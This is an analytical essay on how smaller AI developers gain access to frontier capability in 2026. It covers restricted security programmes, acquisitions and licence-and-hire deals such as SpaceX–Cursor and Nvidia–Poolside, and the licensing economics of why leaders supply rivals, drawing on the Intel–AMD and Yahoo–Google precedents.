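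Wider access leaves open the question of who should approve applicants. Anthropic writes the criteria, judges most applications itself and can withdraw approval, and the applicants include its competitors. It has suggested that an independent body might be the ideal home for large security projects like Glasswing in the medium term, which could partly address concerns about Anthropic's role.

### How long the advantage lasts

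Mythos Preview had a large but not enormous lead over its closest public competitor. ExploitBench measures how many attack goals a model achieves against flawed software. Mosk reports that Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on it, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released 16 days after Glasswing began, scored 40.7. On another test with 898 real flaws, Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 and GPT-5.5 for 120. By the summer, OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol, which *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* calls comparable to Mythos 5. The lead over OpenAI therefore seems to have lasted a few months.

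Anthropic itself also shortened the partners' advantage. Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, let all users search source code for flaws, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. Less than five months after Glasswing began, anyone who could buy Claude could do a central part of the partners' work with a newer model. Anthropic still reserved riskier work, such as developing exploits, for approved users.

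Chinese models with downloadable weights were further behind. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, scored 21.4 on ExploitBench. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 performed similarly on cyber tasks to US models released four to seven months earlier. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, Chinese models would have matched it between August and November 2026. Anthropic's forecast in June was later. It expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months, between December 2026 and June 2027.

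## Acquisitions and licence-and-hire deals

Glasswing's partners could use Mythos only for the work Anthropic allowed, and Anthropic could withdraw access at any time. People hired by a leading developer get much fuller access, because building its products usually means working with its unreleased models. A company that buys a startup can use what the startup has built without asking permission.

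These deals take three forms. A leading developer may absorb a smaller one and move the smaller developer's staff onto the leader's models. A developer that is behind the leaders may buy a company for its staff, data or product. In a licence-and-hire deal, the buyer licenses a startup's technology and hires its key people, and the startup continues as a separate company without them.

| | Absorption by a leader | Purchase by a developer that is behind | Licence-and-hire deal |
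|---|---|---|---|
| People | Join the leader and can use its internal models | Join the buyer | Chosen staff move, the rest stay |
| Weights and methods | Pass to the leader, which may not need them | Pass to the buyer | The buyer may use them, but the startup still owns them |
| Data | Passes to the leader, within the limits of privacy promises | Passes to the buyer, within the same limits | Moves only if the licence covers it |
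| Computing power | The leader supplies it | Whichever side has chips supplies them | The buyer supplies it to the people it hires |
| Customer contracts | Pass to the leader, which may close the product | Pass to the buyer | Stay with the startup |

### Joining a leader

Vercept was a small Seattle startup whose AI agent operated a computer by looking at the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard. Anthropic bought it in February 2026 and soon shut down its product, so Vercept's customers gained nothing from the deal. The startup's team went to work on Claude's ability to use computers, and in March Anthropic released a preview in which Claude could operate a user's Mac. Anthropic had been developing this ability since 2024, so that team can have contributed only part of it.

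The team that left Windsurf for Google in July 2025 is a better example of what new arrivals can build. Legally this was a licence-and-hire deal, because Google did not buy the company. But the roughly 40 people who moved, including Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, became employees of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Four months later Google released Antigravity, a coding tool from Mohan's team in which AI agents edit a program, run it and test the result in a web browser. Early users reported finding the name of Windsurf's old agent in Antigravity's files, which suggests that the team started from code Google had licensed.

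Google launched Antigravity on the same day as Gemini 3, its new flagship model. To have the tool ready by then, the team from Windsurf must have worked with Gemini 3 before its release. A month before joining Google, they had been looking for another supplier of Claude because Anthropic had cut most of Windsurf's supply. At Google, they had early access to a frontier model without paying another company's profit margin.

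An acquisition or licence-and-hire deal gives a startup's staff the highest level of access, but only while they work for the acquirer or hiring company. They can't take the models or confidential methods with them when they leave. The startup's investors get money, and its product may disappear. Such a deal is therefore a poor way to get frontier capability for a developer that wants to stay independent, though it may well be the best way for its engineers.

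### How SpaceX bought Cursor

SpaceX had the computing power Cursor needed, but its Grok models were well behind the frontier. Cursor could offer detailed records of how programmers used its coding tool.

Benzinga's *Why Did SpaceX Buy Cursor?* reports that, according to the merger filing, Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, gave SpaceX an exclusive call option (a right, but not an obligation, to buy at an agreed price) on 19 April 2026. The filing also mentions a "Compute Agreement" between the companies. On 21 April, SpaceX announced that it could either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for joint work. PitchBook (2026) calculated that $60 billion was 30 times Cursor's annualised revenue that spring. It described the $10 billion as a hedge on a bet that only a shortage of computing power was limiting Cursor.

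The option let SpaceX see how the two teams worked together before it committed to a purchase. It also made the purchase less expensive than it looked. SpaceX would have owed $10 billion if it didn't buy Cursor, so the extra cost of buying it was about $50 billion. Cursor would get either a sale or the $10 billion.

Under the June purchase agreement, the number of SpaceX shares Anysphere's owners would receive depended on SpaceX's average share price over the seven trading days before closing (Quartz, 2026). A lower price would have given them more shares. They received 9.7142 SpaceX shares for each Anysphere share when the deal closed on 14 August, according to Ehsan (2026) in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*.

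SpaceX's accounts record a purchase price of $42.5 billion for Cursor, plus $23.4 billion in share awards that employees earn through future work. More than a third of the combined total therefore depends on Cursor's staff staying. The two sums add up to more than $60 billion, perhaps because the share price moved or because SpaceX added new awards.

SpaceX also got a growing business. Ehsan reports that Cursor brought in $608 million of revenue in the 48 days between the closing and the end of September. That is an annual pace of about $4.6 billion, more than twice the pace in April. At that rate, the headline price is about 13 times annual revenue instead of 30.

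Cursor's main gain from its acquisition by SpaceX was computing power from GPUs, the chips that train AI models. Cursor said it would have access to "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world" (Sunil, 2026, *SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of Cursor AI*). SpaceX took over Cursor's supply contracts but had to renegotiate the one with OpenAI.

Cursor's neutrality among models was harder to transfer, especially after SpaceX renamed the tool Grok Build. Truell, Cursor's co-founder, says SpaceX is "continuing to double down" on letting users choose among models. SpaceX has a strong reason to keep offering that choice, because users who leave stop paying and stop producing the data that helped make Cursor worth buying.

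### What the two companies built

The partnership's first large result was Grok 4.5, released in July, 80 days after the option. Cursor says in *Introducing Grok 4.5* that it trained the model jointly with SpaceXAI (SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI). The training text included trillions of tokens of Cursor data on how programmers worked with their code and with AI agents.

Data like this is hard to get elsewhere. Public code usually shows a finished program, while a coding tool can record the request, the agent's first attempt, the resulting error and the correction. But many of the agents in Cursor ran on Claude or OpenAI's models, and Cursor does not say whether it removed their answers before training. If it did not, Grok 4.5 may have been trained partly on competing models' answers.

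The companies then used reinforcement learning on problems that frontier models failed to solve. An engineer specified a problem and a way to check the solution, and a large group of AI agents built, tested and improved a practice environment for it. Cursor says some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. It also used broader training material than it had for its previous model, Composer 2.5, which it trained as a coding specialist.

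Grok 4.5 scored well on independent tests. It received 54 on the Intelligence Index, which the firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests (Artificial Analysis, *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth*, 2026). Its predecessor, Grok 4.3, had scored 38. Grok 4.6 reached 61 in August (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

| Model | Score | Best score at the time of the comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
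| Grok 4.3 | 38 | 60 (Claude Fable 5, July) | 22 |
| Grok 4.5 | 54 | 60 (Claude Fable 5, July) | 6 |
| Grok 4.6 | 61 | 63 (Claude Opus 5, August) | 2 |

Artificial Analysis seems to have adjusted its scoring between July and August, because its August comparison implies a score of 56 for Grok 4.5. The gaps between models' scores are more reliable than the scores, since the leaders' scores rose by a similar amount.

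Grok 4.5 was also cheap to use. On a set of coding tasks, it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and slightly worse than Fable 5, with each model running in its own company's coding tool. It cost about $2.50 per task, compared with $5.07 for GPT-5.5 and $11.80 for Fable 5, partly because it used less than a third as many tokens as either.

Some results were weaker. According to handyai's *Model Drop*, Grok 4.5 scored 62% on DeepSWE, a programming test, in a version that developers run themselves, but 53% in a neutral version, where Fable 5 scored 70%. Artificial Analysis found that Grok 4.5 recalled more facts than Grok 4.3 but guessed much more often when it lacked the answer. Cursor left its own benchmark out of the announcement because it had accidentally trained the model on an earlier copy of Cursor's code.

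Cursor's contribution to the improvement is hard to measure. Grok 4.5 had 1.5 trillion weights, three times as many as its predecessor, and larger models usually do better even without new data. Nobody has published a test of the same model trained without Cursor's data, so the effects of size, data and staff can't be separated. The strong coding results fit what Cursor contributed, but the model also did well at customer service and office work.

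Nearly all of the measured progress came before SpaceX owned Cursor. Artificial Analysis published Grok 4.6's score on 12 August, two days before the purchase closed. A partnership was apparently enough to produce these models, though Cursor might have shared less if it had not expected SpaceX to buy it. The purchase secured Cursor's staff, revenue and future data, and prevented other buyers from acquiring the company.

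Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) quotes Musk's prediction that the next model, Grok 4.7, would "exceed all current models". It came out in September on a new, larger base. In SpaceXAI's own results, published in *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), it beats Claude Fable 5.1 on three of seven tests and loses on four.

| Test | Grok 4.7 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Programming (DeepSWE) | 71.0% | 70.0% |
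| Programming (CursorBench) | 46.3% | 51.8% |
| Long tasks in a command-line terminal | 38.0% | 57.9% |
| Electrical engineering | 64.0% | 56.4% |
| Legal work | 19.6% | 6.7% |
| Clinical reasoning | 56.7% | 62.1% |
| Long office tasks (rating) | 1,657 | 1,678 |

Grok 4.7 costs $2 per million tokens read and $6 per million written, compared with $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1, so a customer might reasonably prefer Grok even for work it does slightly worse. OpenAI and Google have since released GPT-6 and Gemini 4, so the gap may well have widened again.

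### Microsoft and Inflection

A company can hire a startup's engineers without paying the startup, but the startup can sue if the engineers then use its code or confidential methods. A licence removes most of that risk, and the fee gives the startup's investors a reason to accept the team's departure. A licence-and-hire deal can also close faster than an ordinary merger, although regulators have begun to examine these deals.

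Microsoft's March 2024 deal with Inflection became the template for many later ones. Inflection had raised about $1.5 billion and made a chatbot called Pi. Microsoft hired two of its co-founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of its roughly 70 staff, and put Suleyman in charge of its consumer AI. According to press reports, Microsoft paid $650 million, of which about $620 million was for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models and the rest was for Inflection's promise not to sue over the hiring.

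Inflection's staff were more useful to Microsoft than its models, because they had trained large models from scratch and Microsoft wanted to do the same. Microsoft already licensed GPT-4 from OpenAI, so it had little need for Inflection's models, the newest of which nearly matched GPT-4 by Inflection's own account. Inflection continued as a company and kept Pi and ownership of its model weights, but it had lost most of the people who knew how to improve them.

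### Nvidia and Poolside

Nvidia's deal with Poolside in August 2026 covered methods more than finished models. Poolside built its open-weight coding models, called Laguna, with Model Factory, an internal system that prepares data, runs training experiments and tests the results. Poolside says the system can launch experiments in under an hour, when scheduling them once took weeks. Poolside released one Laguna model, with 118 billion weights, less than nine weeks after it began training it.

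Nvidia licensed Poolside's Model Factory and offered 109 of the people who had worked on Laguna jobs working on Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open-weight models. Poolside's three founders are staying, and the company can sell the same system to others because the licence is non-exclusive. Poolside told its investors that the deal was not an acquisition, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory*, which counts it as Nvidia's third deal of this type. The earlier two, with the chip companies Enfabrica and Groq, were for hardware technology.

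The deal's terms come from Poolside's letter to its investors, which the newsletter Newcomer reported first. Nvidia pays $6 billion for the licence and separately invests $1 billion in Poolside, for a total of $7 billion. The $12 billion in some reports is the deal's valuation of Poolside before the investment, not an amount anyone is paying. The investment raises that valuation to $13 billion, and Nvidia's share would be about 8%.

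The licence fee comes to about $55 million for each person who received an offer, compared with roughly $9 million per employee in the Inflection deal. These figures overstate the price of talent because Nvidia also gets a working system. But the system would be worth much less to Nvidia without people who know its faults and which experiments have failed.

Poolside made the deal because it could not get enough chips. Gear Live's *Nvidia Just Paid $6 Billion for a Startup It Didn’t Buy*, citing the letter, reports that Poolside had six weeks at the end of 2025 to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 GPUs, missed the deadline and lost the cluster. Cursor had the same shortage and sold the whole company. Both startups knew how to train models and ended up supplying people to companies with far more computing power.

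### The companies left behind

Four earlier deals are old enough to show what happens to a startup after its leaders go. The payments are press estimates.

| Startup | Buyer | Payment | Who left | What the startup did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Microsoft, March 2024 | $650 million | Two co-founders and most of the staff | Turned to software for businesses |
| Adept | Amazon, June 2024 | About $330 million | The chief executive and about two thirds of the staff | Stopped building general-purpose models and kept working on agents |
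| Character.AI | Google, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Both founders and about 30 of 130 staff | Kept its chatbot app but moved to other developers' open-weight models |
| Windsurf | Google, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | The chief executive, a co-founder and about 40 staff in all | Sold itself to Cognition three days later |

None of the four kept trying to build frontier models as an independent company. Inflection's new chief executive, Sean White, said openly in late 2024 that his company had stopped. The deals were probably not the only cause, because Adept and Character.AI were already struggling to pay for training, and Adept said continuing would have meant spending much of its time raising money. But losing their research teams made it very difficult for any of them to return to frontier models later.

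Character.AI kept its users and its legal problems after its deal with Google. Families sued it over harm to teenagers, and in November 2025 it stopped people under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The families also sued Google, so leaving Character.AI as a separate company did not fully protect Google. Both companies agreed to settle in January 2026.

Windsurf did best as a business, because it still had a product, customers and $82 million in annual recurring revenue. Cognition bought all of these, along with the technology Google had licensed, and Google kept its licence, so both companies got what they wanted. Poolside might be able to reach a similar arrangement, depending on what rights Nvidia negotiated.

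Employees whom the buyer does not hire can do badly. According to press reports, Google's money for Windsurf went mostly to investors and employees who moved to Google, and some recent Windsurf hires expected to get nothing. Cognition then bought Windsurf, promised that all remaining employees would share in the proceeds, and waived the usual waiting periods on their shares. Three weeks later it cut 30 jobs and offered the other employees, about 200 people, nine months' pay to leave.

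In an ordinary acquisition, employees who own shares are paid on the same terms as other holders of the same kind of share. In a licence-and-hire deal, the licence fee goes to the company, and its board decides how to distribute it. People who join a startup for its shares therefore take a risk they may not have known about. Startups may find it harder to recruit if these deals stay common.

### Whether buying a company closes the gap

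SpaceX is the strongest candidate for a developer that reached the frontier with the help of an acquisition. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.6, its gap to the best model narrowed from 22 points to 2. It also had more computing power than almost any other developer and used it to train a much larger model.

Meta also spent heavily on talent. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new laboratory. It then offered some researchers pay packages reportedly worth more than $100 million. By July 2026 its Muse Spark 1.1 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). In August, Axios said both Meta and SpaceX had closed the gap with the leading startups. That seems generous to Meta given the July scores,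 though it had released another model by August.

Microsoft and Amazon got less from their hires. Microsoft released MAI-1-preview 17 months after the Inflection deal, and the model ranked modestly. It is not a fair test of Suleyman's team, because Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI still restricted its work on such models. Amazon put Adept's chief executive, David Luan, in charge of a laboratory for AI agents, which released the agent Nova Act in March 2025. Amazon's Nova models stayed behind the frontier, and Luan left in early 2026, less than two years after the deal.

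All four companies could afford enormous numbers of chips, so computing power alone doesn't explain why some caught up faster. Microsoft and Amazon were under less pressure to catch up, because they could sell OpenAI's or Anthropic's models to their customers while their own improved. Cursor also gave SpaceX a large, continuing supply of data, which neither Inflection nor Adept could have provided. With so few cases, these explanations are only guesses.

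Moonshot's results are a reason to be careful about crediting acquisitions for a model's performance. Its Kimi K3 scored 57 in July, 3 points above Grok 4.5. Moonshot had not bought a company like Cursor, though the US government accuses it of distilling Claude.

Nvidia may be a better test. It has all the chips it needs, but its Nemotron models are well behind the frontier. It has now licensed a complete system for training models and gained the chance to hire the people who built it. The company is working on Nemotron 4, whose largest version will reportedly have at least a trillion parameters.

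## Why a leader supplies a rival, with Intel and Yahoo as earlier cases

Nvidia and SpaceX could pay billions for people who knew how to train models. A smaller developer without that kind of money needs to get frontier capabilities from a leader, which may strengthen a competitor by supplying them. Even so, Google supplies Apple, which makes the main alternative to Google's phone software, and OpenAI sells its flagship model to SpaceX, whose Grok models compete with it. Economists studied this behaviour decades before language models existed, and fairly simple arithmetic explains much of it.

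### When a deal is possible

Let G be the smaller developer's gain from access, compared with its next-best option. Let D be the leader's loss from facing a stronger competitor. Both are measured before any payment. If G is greater than D, a payment between D and G leaves both companies better off.

Suppose G is 10 and D is 6, in millions of dollars. Any price between 6 and 10 benefits both companies, and at a price of 8 each gains 2. If D were 12, no price would benefit both, because the smaller developer would pay at most 10 and the leader would want at least 12.

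If a second leader would serve the smaller developer after the first refused, the smaller developer could get a similar model anyway. The first leader's model is then worth less to it, and G falls to 5. D also falls, from 6 to 1, because the first leader would face a stronger competitor and lose 5 even if it refused.

| | One possible supplier | Second supplier available |
|---|---|---|
| G | 10 | 5 |
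| D | 6 | 1 |
| Prices both sides would accept | 6 to 10 | 1 to 5 |
| Leader's result if it refuses | 0 | −5 |
| Leader's result if it sells at the middle price | 8 − 6 = +2 | 3 − 6 = −3 |

If the smaller developer offers 4, a leader with no competition refuses because supplying would lose it 6, while a leader with competition accepts because supplying would lose it only 1. The second supplier has made the first leader worse off, and refusing would not undo that. Both leaders might do better if neither supplied, but each has a reason to sell once it expects the other to.

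Fosfuri (2006), in *The Licensing Dilemma*, calls the two sides of this trade-off the revenue effect and the profit dissipation effect, and argues that the balance changes when several companies own competing technologies. Between 1986 and 1996, large chemical companies licensed more as the number of potential suppliers rose, up to a point, and then less, perhaps because competition had pushed licence fees too low to be worthwhile. Companies with large market shares also licensed less, as one would expect, since they had more profit to lose. AI has only a few leaders, so an extra supplier probably makes deals more likely.

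### What licensing theory adds

So far D has been a fixed number, but it depends on what the smaller developer would do without a deal. Gallini (1984), in *Deterrence by market sharing*, showed that an established company may license its technology to a potential competitor so that the competitor has less reason to look for something better. Suppose a smaller developer that is refused access has a 30% chance of building a model that would cost the leader 20, so the leader's expected loss is 6. If a licence makes the smaller developer try less hard and the chance drops to 10%, the expected loss falls to 2. The leader can set this saving of 4 against the harm from ordinary competition.

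OpenAI's licence to Microsoft limited Microsoft's own research to some extent, because until October 2025 it came with a restriction on pursuing AGI independently. But this reason for supplying a rival holds only if access reduces the buyer's own research, and Cursor began training its own models while it was still buying from the leading developers.

Licensing can also raise G without raising D, by saving work that the smaller developer would otherwise repeat. *Licensing in the Theory of Innovation* (Gallini and Winter, 1985) distinguishes two savings. A company can replace an inefficient way of making its product, and it can skip research that would only rediscover what another company knows. In AI the second saving could be very large, but mainly for a buyer that licenses research methods and not just API access.

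Sometimes a supplier benefits from the competition itself. Farrell and Gallini (1988), in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, consider customers who must spend money to adapt to a new product. Suppose adapting costs 4 and the product is worth 10. Once a customer has adapted, a monopolist could charge almost 10, and the customer would pay because the 4 is already spent. A customer who expects this won't adapt. If the monopolist licenses a competitor to make the same product, and competition will later hold the price to 5, the customer expects to gain 1 and is willing to buy. The monopolist accepts a lower price to make sales it would otherwise lose.

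Farrell and Gallini found that a monopolist typically does not need such a commitment when the costs of adapting are small. AI is closer to this case, since a company that changes models has to retest its software but seldom has to rebuild it. Customers can also choose among several leaders, so they already have some protection against a price rise. The nearest thing to a second source for a frontier model is probably Microsoft's right to sell OpenAI's models through Azure, but OpenAI granted this right because it needed money for computing power.

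### When refusal pays

A leader that also sells its own product to the public has another reason to refuse, because some of the smaller developer's customers may switch to the leader's product. Economists call it foreclosure when a supplier harms competition by cutting off or weakening rivals that depend on its product, and there is a standard way to check whether this would be profitable for the supplier.

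Suppose a smaller developer has 1,000 customers for a product that runs on a leader's model. The leader earns a margin of $20 a month per customer by supplying the model, and would earn $60 a month from each customer who switched to the leader's own product. If the leader refuses to supply the model, it loses $20,000 a month, and more than 333 customers would have to switch to make up for that.

| Customers who switch to the leader | Margin gained | Margin lost | Net effect of refusing |
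|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $6,000 | $20,000 | −$14,000 |
| 334 | $20,040 | $20,000 | +$40 |
| 600 | $36,000 | $20,000 | +$16,000 |

The leader therefore profits from refusing only if more than a third of the rival's customers switch to the leader's product. In general, the share who switch has to exceed the supply margin divided by the retail margin.

A leader that refuses to supply a smaller developer may lose money even if the developer's customers leave, because they may go to other leaders. Suppose 600 customers leave and divide equally among three leaders' products. The leader that refused gives up $20,000 and gains 200 customers, worth $12,000 in total. The other two leaders gain 200 customers each at no cost. Each leader would therefore prefer that one of the others refuse.

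This helps explain Google's deal with Apple. Few people would give up an iPhone because Siri was mediocre, so Google would win few customers by refusing to supply Apple, and Apple could have gone to OpenAI or Anthropic instead. OpenAI's attempted cutoff of Cursor might also have won it few customers, because Cursor's users could have switched to Claude without leaving the tool.

The test covers only this month's profits. A leader may accept a loss now to keep a competitor from growing, or to keep its model's outputs away from a company it doesn't trust. It may also charge more or delay supplying a new model, which costs less than refusing and drives away fewer customers.

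### Open-weight models as an alternative

A smaller developer can always download an open-weight model, and the better the best one is, the less the developer gains from access to a leader's model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used Artificial Analysis's index of test results to measure the gap between open-weight and closed models on 3 December. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high and counted the days since that model's release.

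| Model on 3 December 2026 | Score | Days behind |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model | 368 | 0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | 337 | 93 |
| Amazon Ergo, the best US open-weight model | 323 | 177 |

The gap grows between releases. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind 29 days later, because nothing better had come out. Among earlier flagship models, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind.

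A gap of three months is close to Epoch AI's average of four, but both may be too small. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or by accident, and the figures suggest that developers of open models benefited more from this. The analysis covers older models, so the exact numbers may no longer hold, but the difference between public and private tests is a good reason for caution.

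Suppose a frontier model would add 10 to a smaller developer's profits and a free open-weight model would add 7, both compared with having no model. G is then 3 instead of 10. D also shrinks, because a leader that refuses will still face a competitor with a fairly good model. If D falls in proportion, from 6 to 1.8, the two companies can still agree on any price between 1.8 and 3. The smaller developer gets access cheaply, and the leader would gain little by refusing.

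The figure of 7 will be too high for some uses and too low for others. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive automated work, while closed developers may keep an advantage by training directly on feedback from their users. A coding tool that needs the best available model for hard problems could therefore have a large G even when the average gap is small.

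G is also larger for a company whose customers will not accept a Chinese model, because its alternative is Ergo, which is about six months behind the frontier instead of three. Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December, so any American developer negotiating with a leader now has a somewhat better alternative.

### Scarce computing power

In May 2026 a smaller developer supplied a leader when Anthropic agreed to rent from SpaceX all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic had planned for revenue and usage to grow tenfold in a year, but in the first quarter they grew at an annual rate of eightyfold, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). It had been rationing customers' usage. On the day the deal was announced, Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits for its coding tool on most paid plans, according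 to its *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*.

Anthropic's G was high because it needed the chips immediately. It had much larger agreements with other companies, including one for 5 gigawatts with Google and Broadcom, but that capacity would only begin to arrive in 2027. SpaceX could deliver more than 300 megawatts within a month.

SpaceX gave up little by renting its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, whichever of two explanations for the deal is right. Musk said that SpaceX had already moved its own training to a newer data centre, Colossus 2, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), citing Bloomberg, attributes the deal to SpaceX's struggles with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. Musk had earlier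 called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil", but this hostility did not prevent a deal that was good for both companies.

The price was $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee at first, for more chips than the original announcement covered. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic earned $11.6 billion of revenue in the second quarter and spent $5.6 billion on compute. If the rented chips produced the same average revenue per dollar of compute spending, they would bring in about $2.6 billion a month. This is only a rough sign that the price was well below G, because Anthropic has other costs and not all its chips serve paying customers.

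The relationship then grew quickly. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two companies' filings and found that by October Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrived. Either company can cancel on 90 days' notice, but only after fixed periods that end in January and March 2027. SpaceX told the US securities regulator in June that it could easily find other customers for the chips because frontier computing power was scarce. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reported that by November SpaceX was making more than half its money by renting computing power to those two companies.

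SpaceX and Anthropic now depend on each other. SpaceX's coding tool offers Claude, and Anthropic runs Claude partly on SpaceX's chips. If Anthropic withdrew its models, SpaceX could give notice on the chips, and that possibility makes it riskier for Anthropic to refuse to supply SpaceX. Nobody has shown that the companies linked the two deals, though IDC suspected a connection. Musk said SpaceX could also reclaim the computing power if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity, and Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, observes that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm.

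The same is true, to a lesser degree, of the big cloud companies. Anthropic's prospectus warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it and might put their own computing needs first, and Anthropic has begun leasing data centres more directly to reduce that risk. A smaller developer that owns many chips can therefore offer a leader computing capacity it badly needs. A startup with only money to offer is in a weaker position, and a shortage of computing capacity can hurt it directly.

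The foreclosure test shows how. It assumed that a leader loses its whole supply margin when it refuses, but a leader that is short of chips can use the freed ones to serve somebody else. Suppose it could earn $15 from another customer for each of the 1,000 it stops supplying. If *s* customers switch to its own product, refusal pays when

60*s* + 15(1,000 − *s*) > 20,000

which is true once *s* reaches 112. The threshold has dropped from a third of the customers to about a ninth. Anthropic gave a shortage of computing power as one of its reasons for cutting Windsurf's supply in 2025, and a leader in that position would indeed have found refusal cheap.

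### Models that speed up research

When a model can do part of the work of AI research, supplying it may cost the leader future sales as well as present ones. In the original case, G was 10 and D was 6. Suppose the leader's newest model would also give the smaller developer an extra 20% chance of catching up. If the smaller developer's catching up would cost the leader 50, D rises by 10, to 16. The smaller developer would gain less than the leader lost, because competition between two equally good models would lower prices and pass some of the profit to customers. If it would gain 20, G rises by 4, to 14. D is now larger than G, so the deal is no longer possible.

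Choi (1997), in *A Dynamic Analysis of Licensing*, describes a "boomerang" effect, in which the supplier's fear of future competition from the buyer distorts a licence. Choi examined grant-back clauses as a remedy. These require the buyer to share any improvements with the supplier, so the supplier does not fall behind on its own technology. Leading AI developers have generally preferred instead to forbid their customers from building competing models.

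They can also sell a model but block the use they consider most dangerous. Anthropic did this when it blocked requests to Fable 5 that could speed up the development of frontier models. Customers who want help with accounting or ordinary programming are unaffected, so most of G remains, while the part of D that comes from faster research falls. How far it falls depends on how well the block works, and ordinary programming, which is still allowed, is a large part of AI research.

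OpenAI's agreement to supply its flagship, Astra, to SpaceX is consistent with the argument, even though SpaceX is plainly a competitor and Astra is a very capable model. SpaceX already had Claude, so OpenAI's refusal would have held back its research very little. No other leader sells an equivalent to a leader's internal-only models. Without the second supplier that brought D down from 6 to 1, D stays high for those models.

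### Intel and AMD

In 1981 IBM introduced a personal computer built around an Intel processor. Large chip buyers commonly insisted on a second source, another company that made the same chip, in case the first ran short or raised its prices. In 1982 Intel signed a ten-year agreement with AMD under which each could become a second source for the other's products. AMD then made Intel's 8086 and 286 processors.

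Intel could have lost far more by refusing AMD at that point than by supplying it, because IBM was a huge customer and could have chosen another chip. Farrell and Gallini's argument also applies. Software companies and computer makers had to invest in products that worked only with Intel's design, and a second manufacturer gave them some assurance about future prices and supply.

By the time Intel launched the 386 in October 1985, buyers had made those investments. People wanted computers that ran their existing programs, so a computer maker could not simply switch to a Motorola chip. Intel also had several factories, so one accident was less likely to stop the supply. Intel decided not to let AMD make the 386. Almost every computer maker that wanted the chip then had to buy it from Intel, so Intel gained nearly all the sales that AMD might have made, far more than the share it needed for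 refusal to be profitable.

AMD took the dispute to arbitration in 1987 and meanwhile worked on a compatible chip without Intel's help. It released the Am386 in March 1991, more than five years after Intel launched the 386 and when Intel was already selling the 486. In 1992 the arbitrator found that Intel had failed to deal in good faith, and awarded AMD more than $10 million and rights to the Intel technology in the Am386. The Supreme Court of California upheld the award in 1994. Intel probably still gained from refusing, because it had kept most of the 386 market to itself for five years.

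A leader in AI might behave the same way, supplying competitors generously while it needs customers, then withholding a new generation once they depend on it. OpenAI followed part of that pattern when it withheld Astra from Cursor and kept serving it older models for a time. But Intel's refusal held AMD back for more than five years, while a smaller AI developer that is refused a frontier model today can download one about three months behind. Intel's customers also had no other supplier of compatible chips, whereas an AI customer can send much the same request to another company's model, and several leaders would like the business.

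A leading AI developer that keeps a model internal withholds more than Intel did, because smaller developers cannot use the model at all. AMD lost the right to make the 386, but its engineers could still buy computers that contained the chip and use them in their work.

### Yahoo and Google

In June 2000 Yahoo chose Google to provide the search results on its website, replacing Inktomi. Yahoo was one of the most popular sites in the world. Google, the supplier, had better search technology but was less than two years old and by far the smaller business.

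Google's D was close to zero and may have been negative. It had few users to lose to Yahoo, and the deal gave it income, many searches to learn from, and its name on Yahoo's results pages. Yahoo's G was the improvement over Inktomi, which was real but not enormous, and with D so low, this arithmetic made the deal an easy one.

Yahoo took a risk by using Google's search engine, because people discovered Google through Yahoo's pages and many began going to Google directly. By 2002 the two companies were competing for users and advertising, and Yahoo reportedly tried to buy Google for about $3 billion. When that failed, it bought Inktomi for $235 million, and then Overture, which sold search advertising and owned two more search engines, for about $1.6 billion. Yahoo kept using Google while its engineers combined the technology it had bought, and switched to its own search engine in February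 2004.

Yahoo used Google's search technology while it needed it, built a replacement, and left when it chose to, as a careful customer should. Google kept growing anyway. By mid-2009 it handled about 65% of searches in the United States, compared with Yahoo's 20% or so, and that July Yahoo agreed to let Microsoft's Bing provide its results. The supply deal was only one cause of Google's lead, since Google also earned more from each search through better advertising, which gave it more to spend on everything else.

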